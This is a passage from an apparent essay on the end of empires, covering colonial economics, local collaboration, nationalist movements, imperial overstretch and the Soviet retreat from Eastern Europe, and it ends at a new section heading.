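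Bonfatti and colleagues model preferences as a transfer to the owners of firms from consumers, who pay higher prices. Voters with few shares should therefore like them less. The data fit the model. A metropole was more likely to adopt preferences when it faced stronger competition from rival empires and when its citizens owned more of the colony's profits, and less likely as the right to vote spread to poorer people. This is only indirect evidence that shareholders gained, since the dataset records tariffs and not profits. One exception to the pattern is that preferences became much stronger in the decade after 1925, even though every metropole in the sample had universal male suffrage by then, so depression and rivalry must have outweighed the voters' interest in cheap goods.

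O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura argue that French and Portuguese families paid relatively high prices for colonial food and raw materials, while trade preferences kept inefficient industries and farms in business. Trade inside an imperial bloc was better than no trade, but open markets would have been better still.

### What governments calculated

On 28 January 1957, less than three weeks after becoming prime minister, Harold Macmillan asked for something like a profit and loss account for each British colony. He wanted to know whether Britain would gain or lose financially if the colony left, and how that weighed against political and strategic considerations. A committee of officials reported that September that the economic arguments were fairly evenly matched and unlikely to decide whether a colony should become independent. The officials were more worried that withdrawing too early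 would cause disorder and damage Britain's reputation.

Macmillan asked a different question from Davis and Huttenback, who compared the empire with a world in which Britain had never had one. A government deciding whether to leave only needs to compare the coming years with and without control. The cost of conquest is irrelevant, and so is any trade that would continue after independence. If most trade would continue, an empire that had been very profitable on average could still be worth almost nothing to keep. Gartzke and Rohner use the same forward-looking comparison in their model.

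The audit came too late to explain the first British exits. India had been independent for almost ten years, and the government had already announced that Ghana would follow in March 1957. Watts's *The 'Wind of Change'* attributes British withdrawal from Africa between 1957 and 1965 partly to deliberate calculations by policy-makers. The officials' answer suggests that those calculations were not mainly about profit.

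In France, the most vocal critic of the empire's cost was the journalist Raymond Cartier. In 1956 he argued in the magazine *Paris Match* that the money France spent on roads, schools and hospitals in Africa would do more good at home. His favourite comparison was the Netherlands, which had become more prosperous than ever after losing Indonesia. This view became known as "Cartierism", and it won over even conservatives who had supported the empire. However, the aid Cartier criticised was a small expense, and France was spending far more on soldiers.

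At a press conference in April 1961, President Charles de Gaulle said that Algeria cost France more than it brought in, and that decolonization was in France's interest and therefore its policy. France was in the seventh year of a war there, so the cost he had in mind was largely that of fighting armed resistance.

### Did empires end because they stopped paying?

Poor returns alone can't easily explain when powers withdraw, since they can evidently last for generations before a power leaves. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura judge that by 1914 empires were at best irrelevant to Europe's long-run growth, and that Italy, Germany and Belgium never had a credible economic reason for acquiring theirs. Yet European governments kept almost all the territory they ruled directly until after 1945. The Soviet Union also subsidised its clients in Eastern Europe for years before it let them go.

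Returns from empire were not at their worst when European powers began to leave their colonies. War and depression had broken up world trade, and from 1914 onwards metropoles relied more on their colonies. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura place the peak of economic integration between the two in the Second World War and roughly the decade after it, when European states were severely short of dollars. Britain left India, Burma and Ceylon in those years, and the Dutch left Indonesia.

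Cogneau and colleagues estimate that the empire cost 0.4 per cent of French GDP in 1833–1869, 0.5 per cent in 1870–1919, 0.6 per cent in 1920–1939 and 3.2 per cent in 1946–1962, after which France left. Most of the increase came from France's decision to fight independence movements in Indochina and Algeria, so the higher cost was at least partly a result of the struggle over independence. This weakens the case that France left because the empire had become too expensive. French West Africa cost little and became independent anyway.

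A defender of the economic explanation can reply that governments act on the costs they expect. The cost of the war in Algeria gave France good reason to avoid a similar war in Senegal or Mali. Because budgets don't record the cost of wars that were avoided, past spending understates what staying would have cost wherever a metropole left before a war began. This is a fair point, but it turns the explanation into one about resistance, which governments measured in money. Low returns still mattered, because they left little to offset the expected cost of staying.

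For firms, the decision depended on whether they needed colonial rule to do business. The economist Paul Baran argued in 1957 that international companies would do better with moderate nationalist leaders than with colonial governments whose stubbornness was driving people towards communism. Some evidence supports him. American, Swiss and German companies seem to have earned comparable returns in Asia, Africa and South America without colonies. If French firms wanted to leave, collapsing profits were not necessarily the reason, since the historian Samir Saul found in 2016 that French investments in North Africa had not become less profitable after the war.

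Companies that expected to operate as before were often disappointed. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura report that forced transfers and nationalizations of European property followed the end of empire almost everywhere. European governments demanded compensation, usually without success.

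## Resistance and the loss of local collaborators

French West Africa cost France little because Africans paid for almost all of their own government. They also did most of the governing. Chiefs collected taxes and found labourers, while African clerks, interpreters and soldiers carried out orders in districts with very few French officials. French rule therefore depended on their cooperation, which they could withdraw.

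### Robinson's theory of collaboration

Ronald Robinson, who wrote *The Imperialism of Free Trade* with John Gallagher, turned this dependence into a general theory in a chapter of *Studies in the theory of imperialism* (1972). *Cooperation and Empire* (Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues) summarises it as the claim that local collaboration helped to create empires, preserve them and eventually dissolve them. Robinson asked how a few European officials had controlled such large and varied societies, and how fairly small nationalist elites later persuaded the Europeans to leave. He argued that Europeans could rule while enough local intermediaries worked with them, and that nationalists succeeded by winning those intermediaries over.

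Collaborators could work with a foreign power while disapproving of its rule, as long as they expected to do better by cooperating than by opposing it. The Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled a large state in southern India, cooperated with the British from the late eighteenth century on condition that they supply troops for use against his Indian rivals. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the rulers of Bengal, offered his services to the British in the 1770s, although he wrote that the East India Company was draining Bengal's wealth and harming both nobles and ordinary people.

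Robinson probably meant "collaboration" neutrally, but many readers associate it with treason under Nazi occupation, so Bührer and colleagues mostly prefer "cooperation". They also warn against overestimating how much consent cooperation involved. Officials often coerced people into declaring loyalty, and when cooperation failed, the colonial state usually tried to enforce it with violence.

Metropoles often undermined their bargains with local collaborators by demanding more from them. Gallagher's later work on India, as Hack describes it, found that the more the British interfered to raise revenue and develop the country, the more their subjects organised in response, first locally, then provincially and nationally. A more active government needed more collaborators and had to offer each of them more. Before the First World War, Britain could treat the Indian Army as an almost free resource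 for imperial campaigns. Between the wars, it had to pay when it used the army abroad, as at Shanghai in 1927.

A metropole that loses collaborators can replace them with its own soldiers and officials, who usually know less about the place and cost more. In Gartzke and Rohner's model, this is a fall in occupation effectiveness, ρ_N. The metropole can also offer better terms, such as elected councils or senior posts, but these give local politicians the means to demand more. Or it can leave, preferably while a friendly successor can take over.

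After the Second World War, Britain tried to recruit educated Africans in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, into local councils, where it hoped their influence would stay local, but political parties organised across the whole territory. After riots in 1948, the nationalist Kwame Nkrumah argued that only an African government could contain the disorder, and in 1951 his party won an election while he was in prison. The British accepted him as a partner and came to admire how effectively he repressed the trade unions. The colony became independent in 1957.

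### India, 1942–1947

In the early 1940s the Indian Civil Service, the corps of senior administrators, had about 1,200 officers for almost 300 million people in the provinces under British rule. Roughly half of these officers were Indian, as were nearly all of the roughly 200,000 police and the far more numerous clerks and village headmen. Indian princes ruled another 90 million people under British supervision. The Indian Army had about 200,000 men in 1939 and grew during the war to about 2.5 million, all volunteers.

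The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, governed most of India's provinces from 1937 until 1939, when its ministers resigned because the viceroy had taken India into the war without consulting them. In March 1942 London sent the minister Stafford Cripps to promise India self-government as a dominion after the war, but Congress rejected the terms, and in August it called on the British to quit India at once. The government arrested the Congress leaders the next morning. Crowds then attacked railways, telegraph lines and police stations, particularly in Bihar and the neighbouring districts of the United Provinces. The viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, told Churchill that it was by far the most serious rebellion since 1857.

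Britain suppressed the rising within a few weeks. It used 57 battalions, which were available because India was a base for the war against Japan, and arrested more than 60,000 people by the end of the year. Officials counted about a thousand dead, and nationalists estimated many more. Most Indian soldiers, police and civil servants obeyed orders throughout, so the rising alone did not break the collaborative system.

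By 1946 that system was much weaker, although there was no rising on the scale of 1942. London had stopped recruiting British officers to the civil service during the war, and many of those who remained were exhausted or due to retire. Congress won most provinces in the elections of 1945–46, so Indian officials could expect to work for the people they had helped to imprison. The army tried Indian officers who had fought on the Japanese side, but after a public outcry its commander-in-chief cancelled their sentences of transportation for life because he feared for the army's discipline. In February 1946 a mutiny spread from Bombay through much of the Royal Indian Navy, and police went on strike in Bihar and elsewhere that year. Hindus and Muslims were also killing each other in large numbers, and the police often took sides.

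In September 1946 Linlithgow's successor, Lord Wavell, sent London a plan for withdrawing from India in stages by the end of March 1948, because he did not think the administration could last much longer. The government rejected the plan but largely accepted his assessment, and in February 1947 it announced that Britain would leave by June 1948. Cripps told the House of Commons on 5 March that Britain could instead rebuild the services and send considerably more troops, but would then have to stay for at least fifteen to twenty years, because it would take that long to reorganise the services on a stable basis.

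Nobody can check Wavell's forecast, because Britain left in August 1947, and a viceroy who wanted a decision from London had reason to emphasise the danger. Cripps's statement is more useful here because it describes what Britain could have done to keep control, which would mainly have meant replacing the people who had been governing India on its behalf.

### Equal pay and citizenship in French Africa

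Collaborators can also make an empire too expensive to keep while still cooperating with it. Cooper (2013) argues in *Out of Empire* that Africans who worked within the institutions of the French empire threatened its stability as much as national liberation movements did. After 1945 France wanted more exports from its colonies and needed a new justification for ruling them. It offered economic development and a limited political voice, and Africans used the offer to make claims that France had not intended.

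In 1945 a small electorate in West Africa sent ten deputies to the assembly that was writing a new French constitution. Their presence helped bring about the abolition of forced labour in April 1946. The overseas deputies walked out when the majority seemed about to reject their minimum demands on citizenship. A constitution made without them would have had no legitimacy in Africa, so the majority gave way and made everyone in the overseas territories a citizen, with the right to keep Islamic or customary family law.

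African workers then argued that equal citizens should receive equal pay. Workers used that slogan in a general strike in Senegal in 1946. They did not win equal wages, but they forced officials to apply the French system of collective bargaining. A railway strike in 1947–48 lasted up to five months. Unions and officials agreed that Africa needed a labour code, but no code could discriminate by race, which made the stakes so high that the legislature took six years to pass one. African workers won a 40-hour week and paid holidays, and in 1956 wage earners in private firms gained the family allowances that public employees already had.

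By 1956 French officials were tired of African demands for equality with citizens in France. A minister complained that year that citizenship had come to mean equal wages, labour law and social security, "in brief, equality in standard of living". Refusing outright risked a second war like the one in Algeria. A law of 1956 therefore gave the African territories universal suffrage and elected governments with their own budgets. A nurse or railway worker in Senegal who wanted higher pay would now have to ask a government that depended on Senegalese taxpayers. Léopold Senghor, a Senegalese deputy and later the country's president, objected that France was breaking Africa into territories too small and poor to matter. Guinea chose independence in 1958, and the rest of French West Africa became independent in 1960.

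Cooper's account explains why France left a region that cost it little. Huillery's budget figures measure what the territory had already cost, but officials were worried about what French citizens in Africa could ask for next. The eventual cost to France is uncertain, since private employers and the territories' own budgets would have paid for part of those demands.

The mechanism also depends on what the metropole has offered its subjects. The claims had force because France had promised equality and seated African deputies in its legislature, so a French minister could be embarrassed by the promise. Cooper notes that empire broke down in the French and British colonies, where the rulers had hoped for more participation, before it did in the Portuguese ones, where they had not. A metropole that offers its subjects nothing avoids this kind of pressure, though Portugal faced armed movements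 instead.

### Nationalist movements since 1816

India and French West Africa could be unusual, so it helps to compare many territories over a long period. Wimmer and Feinstein (2010), in *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001*, followed 145 of today's countries from 1816 until they became nation-states or the study period ended in 2001. By then, 139 had become nation-states. They counted a country as a nation-state once it had a written constitution in the name of a nation of equal citizens and controlled its own foreign policy. The data therefore include colonies, parts of land empires, and independent monarchies such as Japan.

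The study uses event history analysis, which treats each territory in each year as a separate observation and estimates how different conditions change the odds that the territory becomes a nation-state that year. The main model has 16,488 observations. The table shows the model's coefficients as multipliers of the yearly odds.

| Condition | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| A nationalist organisation exists | 1.087 | 3.0 |
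| Each further year since the first one was founded | 0.007 | 1.01 |
| Each war in the territory | 0.481 | 1.6 |
| Each war elsewhere in the empire | 0.297 | 1.35 |
| Each neighbour that became a nation-state in the past five years | 0.512 | 1.7 |
| Each territory in the same empire that did so | 0.124 | 1.13 |
| Each extra percentage point of world power held by a dependent's metropole | −0.047 | 0.95 |

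The last coefficient combines 0.061, the effect in all territories, with −0.108, the additional effect in dependents. World power here is an index of population, industry and military strength.

Wimmer and Feinstein conclude that nation-states emerged when power shifted towards nationalists, whether or not economic and cultural change had prepared the society for one. War weakened the ruling elites, and new states nearby or in the same empire gave nationalists allies and a model to copy. Literacy, higher government spending and industrialisation, measured by railway length, did not make a nation-state more likely.

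These findings fit Robinson's theory but do not test it directly, because Wimmer and Feinstein measured nationalist organisations, not the cooperation of chiefs or civil servants. They also did not separate voluntary withdrawal from military defeat, so the wars in the table include some that the metropole lost.

The result for the metropole's power disappears when the model compares each territory only with itself over time, and it is weak after 1914. From the 1970s it reverses, mainly because the Soviet Union broke up while Moscow still held a very large share of world power. Wimmer and Feinstein acknowledge that their argument does not account for a metropole that is unwilling to use its power, and they say that Britain and France planned and supported their own withdrawal from much of Africa. They suggest that yearly data may also be too coarse to capture how quickly power shifted inside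 Moscow in 1991.

### Old resistance and sudden exits

Resistance began long before the withdrawals it is supposed to explain. Indians rebelled in 1857. The United States fought Philippine nationalists from 1899 to 1913, by Klose's dating, but the Philippines did not become independent until 1946. Wimmer and Feinstein estimate that, after allowing for nationalist movements, wars and new neighbouring states, the yearly chance of becoming a nation-state was roughly constant until the Second World War and then rose sharply. Something beyond the strength of the movements must have changed.

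Kenya and Malaya seem even harder cases, because Britain won both wars and left anyway. The Mau Mau rising in Kenya began in 1952 among the Kikuyu, many of whom had lost land to white settlers. British forces had largely defeated it by 1956, after killing more than 10,000 people by the official count, hanging more than a thousand and moving about a million into guarded villages. Kenya became independent in 1963. In Malaya, communist guerrillas, who probably never numbered more than about 8,000, began a war in 1948. The British moved roughly half a million people, mostly ethnic Chinese, into guarded settlements, and had reduced the guerrillas to remnants by independence in 1957.

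A defender of Robinson can answer that resistance is different from the loss of collaborators. Hostility can last for generations while officials and soldiers keep working, and then cooperation can collapse in a few years, because it depends on how long people expect the rulers to stay. A policeman has good reason to obey foreign rulers he expects to be there in twenty years, but if he thinks they will leave in two, he has to consider who will employ him next. His caution weakens the government, which leads others to expect an early departure too. This would explain why India was governable in 1942 and, in Wavell's judgement, nearly ungovernable four years later. It would also explain why independence spread within empires, since each exit changed expectations in the remaining territories.

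Britain also needed local allies to win its wars, and had to reward them. In Kenya it armed Kikuyu loyalists and gave them advantages in land and voting. In Malaya it promised self-government and worked with an alliance of Malay, Chinese and Indian parties that won 51 of the 52 elected seats in 1955. The alliance had strong reasons to oppose the guerrillas, but it expected to govern the country itself. After independence, British forces kept their bases in Malaya and British companies kept their rubber and tin. Winning helped Britain choose its successors, but did not give it local allies who would go on governing on its behalf.

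Britain's choices in Kenya were limited. The Colonial Secretary told the Cabinet in 1962 that officials there thought independence was coming too fast but could think of no way to slow it down, and that delay might provoke a violent reaction. The British had hoped to separate moderate nationalists from violent ones, but they handed power to Jomo Kenyatta, whom they had imprisoned as a leader of the Mau Mau rising.

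Wimmer and Feinstein argue that the two wars also reduced Britain's willingness to hold other colonies and hastened independence in Ghana. The Kenyan war can't have started Ghana's move to independence, because Nkrumah had won his election more than a year before the Kenyan emergency began, but the wars may have made that move harder to stop.

This reply works less well for French West Africa. In a 1958 referendum, every territory except Guinea voted to remain in a community led by France, so most local politicians were still willing to cooperate. Yet France let the territories go two years later. Cooper's argument that cooperation became more expensive fits this case better than the claim that France ran out of collaborators.

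Hack reports a more general objection from John Darwin, who accepts that collaborators demanded more over time but attributes this mostly to Britain's weakness and changes in world politics. In India, at least, the order of events favours Darwin's view. The British government made its largest offer, the promise of self-government that Cripps took to Delhi, in March 1942, a few weeks after Japan captured Singapore and five months before the rebellion.

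## Overstretch and deliberate retrenchment

The weakness that Darwin blames for the end of the British Empire was relative. Britain produced far more in 1947 than in the 1860s, when its power was at its height, but by 1947 the United States and the Soviet Union produced even more. An overstretched metropole leaves because other economies have done better than its own, whereas the metropole in Gartzke and Rohner's model leaves because its own economy has done well.

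### Why a dominant position gets more expensive

The political scientist Robert Gilpin (1981) argued in *Equilibrium and Decline* that a dominant state expands until further expansion would cost as much as it brings in. After that, the cost of keeping what it has tends to rise faster than its ability to pay.

A dominant state becomes overstretched partly because other states copy the weapons, industrial methods and forms of organisation that gave it its lead. Empires speed up the copying by teaching these things to the people they rule. The dominant state must then spend more to keep the same margin. Its allies contribute less than their share because they expect it to defend the existing order in its own interest. Gilpin's examples include the American colonists, who resisted paying for their defence before 1776.

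At home, growth slows as an economy uses up the gains from the inventions that drove it. Soldiers become more expensive as civilian wages rise, and richer citizens want more private goods and public services. National income has to cover defence, consumption and investment. Governments find consumption the hardest to cut, so they tend to let investment or defence fall instead, and lower investment slows growth further.

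The historian Paul Kennedy coined the term "imperial overstretch" and popularised the idea in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). He warned that the United States already had more obligations than it could defend at once, and the History News Network revived the passage during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

An example shows how the gap opens. Suppose a metropole and its main rival each produce 100 units a year. The rival spends 5 per cent of its income on arms, and the metropole must match that sum to keep its dependents. The metropole's economy grows by 2 per cent a year and the rival's by 4 per cent. Meanwhile, the metropole's citizens slowly consume a larger share of its income.

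| | Start | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropole's income | 100 | 149 | 221 |
| Rival's income | 100 | 219 | 480 |
| Cost of matching the rival | 5 | 11 | 24 |
| Share of metropole's income spent on defence | 5% | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| Share consumed | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Share left for investment | 20% | 15.6% | 10.1% |

The metropole ends up more than twice as rich as at the start, but its investment rate has halved. In practice the squeeze would come sooner, because lower investment would reduce the growth rate that the table holds constant. If in year 20 the metropole gave up commitments that made up 40 per cent of its defence costs, the burden would fall to 4.4 per cent of income and take about 26 years to return to 7.4 per cent. If both economies grew at the same rate, the burden would stay at 5 per cent.

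The example assumes that the metropole must match its rival's spending, which is questionable. Gilpin conceded that military costs had recently tended to take a smaller share of national income, partly because modern weapons do so much damage for their price. A dominant state can also get others to finance its position. Between 1961 and 1971 the United States paid for troops abroad and the Vietnam War partly by issuing dollars, which its allies accepted because they had an interest in American protection.

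Kennedy's critics, whose case War on the Rocks (2015) summarises, added that defence spending doesn't necessarily drain an economy. They also thought he had picked the wrong superpower, since the Soviet Union fell to overstretch while the United States was about to enter a long expansion.

### Great powers in decline since 1870

If Gilpin and Kennedy were right about costs, we would expect declining states to have cut their commitments. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent 2011) examines eighteen cases of acute decline since 1870, in which a great power fell in the ranking by economic output and did not regain its place for at least five years. Between eleven and fifteen of the declining states retrenched, or 61 to 83 per cent.

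*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that declining powers cut back more the faster they fell. Over five years, they reduced their military personnel by 0.8 per cent on average, while other great powers added 2.1 per cent. Military spending rose by about 2 per cent in the declining states and by 8.4 per cent in the others. Declining powers were also 26 per cent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state, and those that fell furthest signed about twice as many new alliance agreements.

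Six of the fifteen retrenching states later recovered their rank, and none of the three states that failed to retrench did. With only three states in the second group, this is limited evidence that retrenchment helps recovery. If retrenchment made no difference and the six recoveries fell at random among the eighteen states, there would be about a 27 per cent chance that none of those three recovered.

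For their 2018 book, *Twilight of the Titans*, MacDonald and Parent revised the list to sixteen cases. Two of those states kept their existing policy, one expanded and the rest retrenched, according to The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019). The historian Philip Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, accepts the general argument but objects to measuring decline by output alone. On that measure, neither the United States nor Communist China has ever declined, even though tens of millions of Chinese starved during the Great Leap Forward. Zelikow would rather have collected periods when leaders believed their country was declining, because leaders act on their beliefs. Britain is the declining power in six of the sixteen cases, as Defense One (2018) notes, so the result depends heavily on one country's behavior.

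None of these measures records whether a state gave up a dependent, which is a larger problem for explaining the end of empires. A government can trim its army and sign treaties while its empire grows. The United States overtook Britain in output in the early 1870s, according to the figures MacDonald and Parent use. Britain then occupied Egypt in 1882 and took a large part of tropical Africa. Gilpin attributes this expansion to decline, arguing that Britain seized territory to keep out rivals that were growing stronger, more to limit its losses than to make gains.

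### Why declining powers hold on

Gilpin doubted that declining states would often choose retrenchment. Allies and rivals treat a withdrawal as a sign of weakness, so one concession can bring demands for more. He also thought that a long-dominant people comes to see its position as natural, and then neither makes concessions to challengers nor pays enough to hold them off.

Domestic interests also resist retrenchment. Officers, contractors, settlers and colonial officials stand to lose when a commitment ends, while the savings are spread thinly over all taxpayers. In their *Foreign Affairs* article *The Wisdom of Retrenchment* (2011), MacDonald and Parent acknowledge this opposition but conclude that pessimists exaggerate its effect. In their data, democracies and dictatorships retrenched about equally often. The reviewer in Defense One thought that regime type did matter.

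The two sides may be talking about different decisions. MacDonald and Parent measure a state's total effort, while prestige and domestic interests are tied to particular places. France gave Morocco and Tunisia independence in March 1956, and in the same year sent large numbers of conscripts to Algeria, where about a million settlers lived. Its policy as a whole was partly retrenchment, even though it was increasing its military commitment in Algeria.

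### Britain, 1945–47

Britain ended the Second World War owing other countries about £3.4 billion, roughly seven times its pre-war external debt, and had sold more than £1 billion of foreign investments. In August 1945 the United States abruptly ended Lend-Lease, the programme through which it had supplied Britain without immediate payment. The economist John Maynard Keynes, then advising the Treasury, warned ministers of a "financial Dunkirk". He negotiated an American loan of $3.75 billion, signed in December. Its main conditions concerned currency and trade rather than colonies, and they required Britain to let holders of sterling convert their current earnings into dollars within a year of the loan taking effect.

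Keynes complained that much of Britain's deficit came from stationing soldiers and paying allies abroad, so that the country was in effect borrowing dollars to police other people's territory. In early 1947 Britain still had about 1.4 million people in uniform, and a coal shortage had shut down much of its industry.

In one week in February 1947, the British government moved to give up three overseas commitments. On 14 February the Cabinet agreed to refer Palestine, which Britain governed under an international mandate, to the United Nations. On 20 February the prime minister, Clement Attlee, announced that Britain would withdraw from India. The next day British diplomats told the United States that British aid to Greece and Turkey would stop at the end of March.

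Money did not matter equally in each British withdrawal. In India the British government was responding mainly to the collapse of local rule, although the finances had also changed. Britain had agreed in 1939 to pay for Indian forces serving overseas, and by the end of the war it owed India more than £1 billion. In Palestine about 100,000 British soldiers were trying to contain a Jewish insurgency and a conflict between Jews and Arabs that no British proposal had settled. More money would have kept the soldiers there but would not have produced a settlement.

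Greece is the purest case of overstretch, because the Greek government, which Britain was supporting against communist insurgents, wanted the British to stay. The chancellor, Hugh Dalton, had been pressing for months to end the expense. Britain could leave because the United States was willing to take over, and in March 1947 President Harry Truman asked Congress for $400 million in aid for Greece and Turkey.

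The same shortage of money made other dependents more valuable. Malaya's rubber and tin earned dollars, which Britain badly needed, and ministers hoped that African crops would too. Attlee also wanted to withdraw from most of the Middle East, but the chiefs of staff threatened to resign, and Britain kept its base at Suez. The savings came too late to protect the currency. Sterling became convertible in July 1947, holders rushed to exchange it, and the government suspended convertibility after five weeks, with most of the loan gone.

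Twenty years later, Britain again withdrew after a currency crisis. It devalued the pound from $2.80 to $2.40 in November 1967 and announced two months later that its forces would leave the region east of Suez by 1971. Hack treats these events as the practical end of Britain's world role.

### What Eastern Europe cost Moscow

In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had more than half a million soldiers in East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. By the end of 1989 communist parties had lost their monopoly on power across the region, and Soviet troops had not intervened.

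After 1945 Moscow took reparations, factories and cheap goods from Eastern Europe, worth by one estimate about as much as the United States gave Western Europe under the Marshall Plan. The political scientist Valerie Bunce argued in 1985 that the bloc had since turned from an asset into a liability. Its governments had little support at home and relied on rising living standards to keep order. When they ran short, Moscow had to help, because an uprising would be worse. Their weakness gave them bargaining power, and the help they received lowered consumption and investment in the Soviet Union.

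The Soviet Union sold its allies oil and raw materials below the world price and bought their machinery for more than it would have fetched elsewhere. In 1983 the economists Michael Marrese and Jan Vanous recalculated this trade at world prices and treated the difference as a subsidy, which they put at $5.3 billion to $6.3 billion a year for 1974–78. They thought Moscow was paying for loyalty and military position. By their figures, the average yearly subsidy was about $58 a head in Bulgaria, a very obedient ally, and slightly below zero in Romania, which had the most independent foreign policy in the bloc. *Soviet Subsidies to Eastern Economies* counts Soviet aid of all kinds to other communist governments and puts it at nearly $2 billion in 1971 and nearly $24 billion in 1980.

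The size of the estimated subsidy depends on what East European machinery was worth. Suppose Moscow sells oil worth 100 for 70 and pays 100 for machines. If the machines would fetch 50 in the West, the subsidy is 80. If they would fetch 80, it is 50. Critics thought Marrese and Vanous had marked the machines down too far. Others, notably the economist Franklyn Holzman, argued that the bloc worked like a customs union. Its members had cut themselves off from cheaper Western suppliers, so prices inside it differed from world prices for everyone, without any intention to subsidise. One proposed test was whether machinery was also overpriced in trade among the East European states themselves. If it was, the customs union would explain the pattern, and if it wasn't, Marrese and Vanous would be right.

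CIA analysts writing while Gorbachev was in power saw costs for both Moscow and Eastern Europe. Soviet oil had stayed below the world market price in the 1970s, but its price had risen so much that Eastern Europe had to send a growing volume of goods to pay for it. Moscow also failed to turn its subsidies into influence. Randall Stone's *Satellites and Commissars*, based on archives in Moscow, Warsaw and Prague, describes how the satellites frustrated repeated Soviet attempts to reduce the subsidy.

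The Soviet Union's Eastern European clients appear to have gained from their trade arrangement with it, since their economies suffered when it ended. At the start of 1991 the Soviet Union moved this trade to world prices and hard currency. In *Making Sense of the Soviet Trade Shock in Eastern Europe*, Dani Rodrik separated the damage into worse prices, lost markets and the loss of subsidised imports. He found the combined shock large enough to account for the entire fall in Hungary's output.

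The timing of Moscow's retreat from Eastern Europe fits poorly with an explanation based on subsidies. The bloc set its oil price by averaging world prices over the previous five years, so after the world price collapsed in 1986, Eastern Europe for a time paid more than the market rate. The oil subsidy had therefore shrunk or disappeared shortly before Moscow gave up control. The garrisons were still expensive, however, and the East European governments had large debts to Western banks that somebody might have to cover.

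### The decision not to use force

Soviet leaders had begun to doubt the value of intervention before Gorbachev. In December 1981, with the trade union Solidarity challenging the Polish government, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the Politburo that the Soviet Union should not send troops even if Solidarity took power. He was worried about Western sanctions. The Politburo never had to act on his advice, because the Polish army imposed martial law itself.

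Gorbachev took office in March 1985 and told the allied leaders that they were responsible for their own countries. In December 1988 he promised the United Nations that every nation would have freedom of choice, and announced the withdrawal of 50,000 soldiers from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. In Poland's June 1989 election, Solidarity won every lower-house seat it was allowed to contest and 99 of the 100 Senate seats. When a non-communist became prime minister in August, Moscow accepted him.

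Each time Moscow refused to intervene, people elsewhere learned what they could risk. Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. The East German police decided not to attack a crowd of about 70,000 in Leipzig on 9 October, knowing that Soviet troops would not help them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In 1990 Moscow accepted German unification inside NATO and agreed to take its soldiers home, in return for about 15 billion marks in West German grants and credits. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet bloc's military alliance, dissolved in July 1991.

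### Decline or new ideas?

The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that decline explains most of the Soviet retrenchment. From the mid-1970s the Soviet economy grew more slowly than its rivals', while defence took perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of output, against about 6 per cent in the United States. Western companies had begun to spread research and production across many countries, and the Soviet Union, shut out of those networks, was falling further behind in technology. Brooks and Wohlforth also found that many senior officers and conservative politicians accepted the need to cut commitments, and that none had a workable alternative. Anders Åslund concludes in *The Myth of Output Collapse after Communism* (2000) that the Soviet economy was in far worse shape than outsiders generally understood, which strengthens this account a little.

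The historian Robert English traced Gorbachev's ideas to scholars and officials who had been questioning the conflict with the West since the 1950s and 1960s, well before the economy stagnated. He argued that in 1985 the country was stagnating but not in collapse, so another leader could have muddled through for years. Jacques Lévesque, in *The Enigma of 1989*, emphasised that Gorbachev expected to keep influence after giving up coercion. In this account, Gorbachev believed that reformed communist parties could win real support and that their countries would remain allies in a less divided Europe. An invasion would have wrecked that project and strengthened his opponents at home.

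The argument depends on what a different leader would have done, which nobody can observe. But the two accounts explain different parts of the decision. Falling behind gave any Soviet leader a reason to reduce spending, but it does not show that he had to let East Germany go. A general could accept fewer tanks and still oppose a united Germany in NATO. Soviet troops were already in place in 1989, so using them would have involved little direct expense. The main consequences would have been the loss of Western credit and the end of reform, which matter most to a government that wants both. China's leaders also wanted Western trade and governed a poorer country, yet they sent the army against demonstrators in Beijing on the day of Poland's 1989 election.

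Andropov, who was no reformer, advised against sending Soviet troops into Poland in 1981. His advice is the best evidence that Soviet restraint did not depend on reformist leaders. However, he had a Polish general, Wojciech Jaruzelski, who was willing to suppress Solidarity.

### Choosing what to drop

Overstretch can lead a power to withdraw only if it is declining relative to another power, which might never happen to a state with a decisive AI advantage. The power must also be able to drop commitments separately, and the ones it drops must cost more to defend than they contribute. India before 1914 would have been a poor candidate for withdrawal because its army cost Britain almost nothing.

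*The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East* (MacDonald and Parent, 2024) lists four conditions that make retrenchment more likely: capable allies can take over, one withdrawal does not endanger other commitments, defenders have the advantage over attackers, and the declining state ranks low enough among the great powers to fear losing that status. In past cases, states with at most two of these conditions retrenched 44 to 67 per cent of the time, and those with three or four always did.

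The first two conditions separate the British case from the Soviet one. Britain could hand responsibility for Greece to the United States and still hold Malaya. Moscow had no ally to take over Poland, and giving up Poland made it much harder to hold East Germany. By this reasoning, the Soviet Union should have been slower to leave than Britain, but it lost all of Eastern Europe within months.

The Soviet Union did not give up its least important commitments first. Its last troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, but that year it was still spending billions of dollars on distant Cuba while letting go of the countries between its own border and NATO.

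## Politics at home: who gains, who pays and who can block withdrawal

The Soviet Union kept paying for Cuba while it let Poland go, which it probably would not have done if it had ranked its commitments by cost and value. Officers, settlers, exporters, conscripts and taxpayers want different things from a dependent, and some are much better placed than others to stop a withdrawal, so no state decides as one person would.

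A few people profit from an empire while many taxpayers each pay a small part of its cost. In *The End of Empires*, the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt (1997) considers what could weaken the influence of those who profit. They may no longer need the empire, because officers find another way to justify their budget or exporters find another market. They may also want the empire as much as ever but lose their place in the governing coalition. Spruyt thinks the Soviet government could hide the cost of empire from Russians until Gorbachev allowed open debate.

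If worldwide changes ended the empires, the details of French or Portuguese politics should matter little, and empire itself is probably obsolete. But if the explanation requires domestic politics, Spruyt argues, so many empires could have ended in one generation partly by coincidence, unless the main imperial powers all went through similar changes at home.

### Veto points in four metropoles

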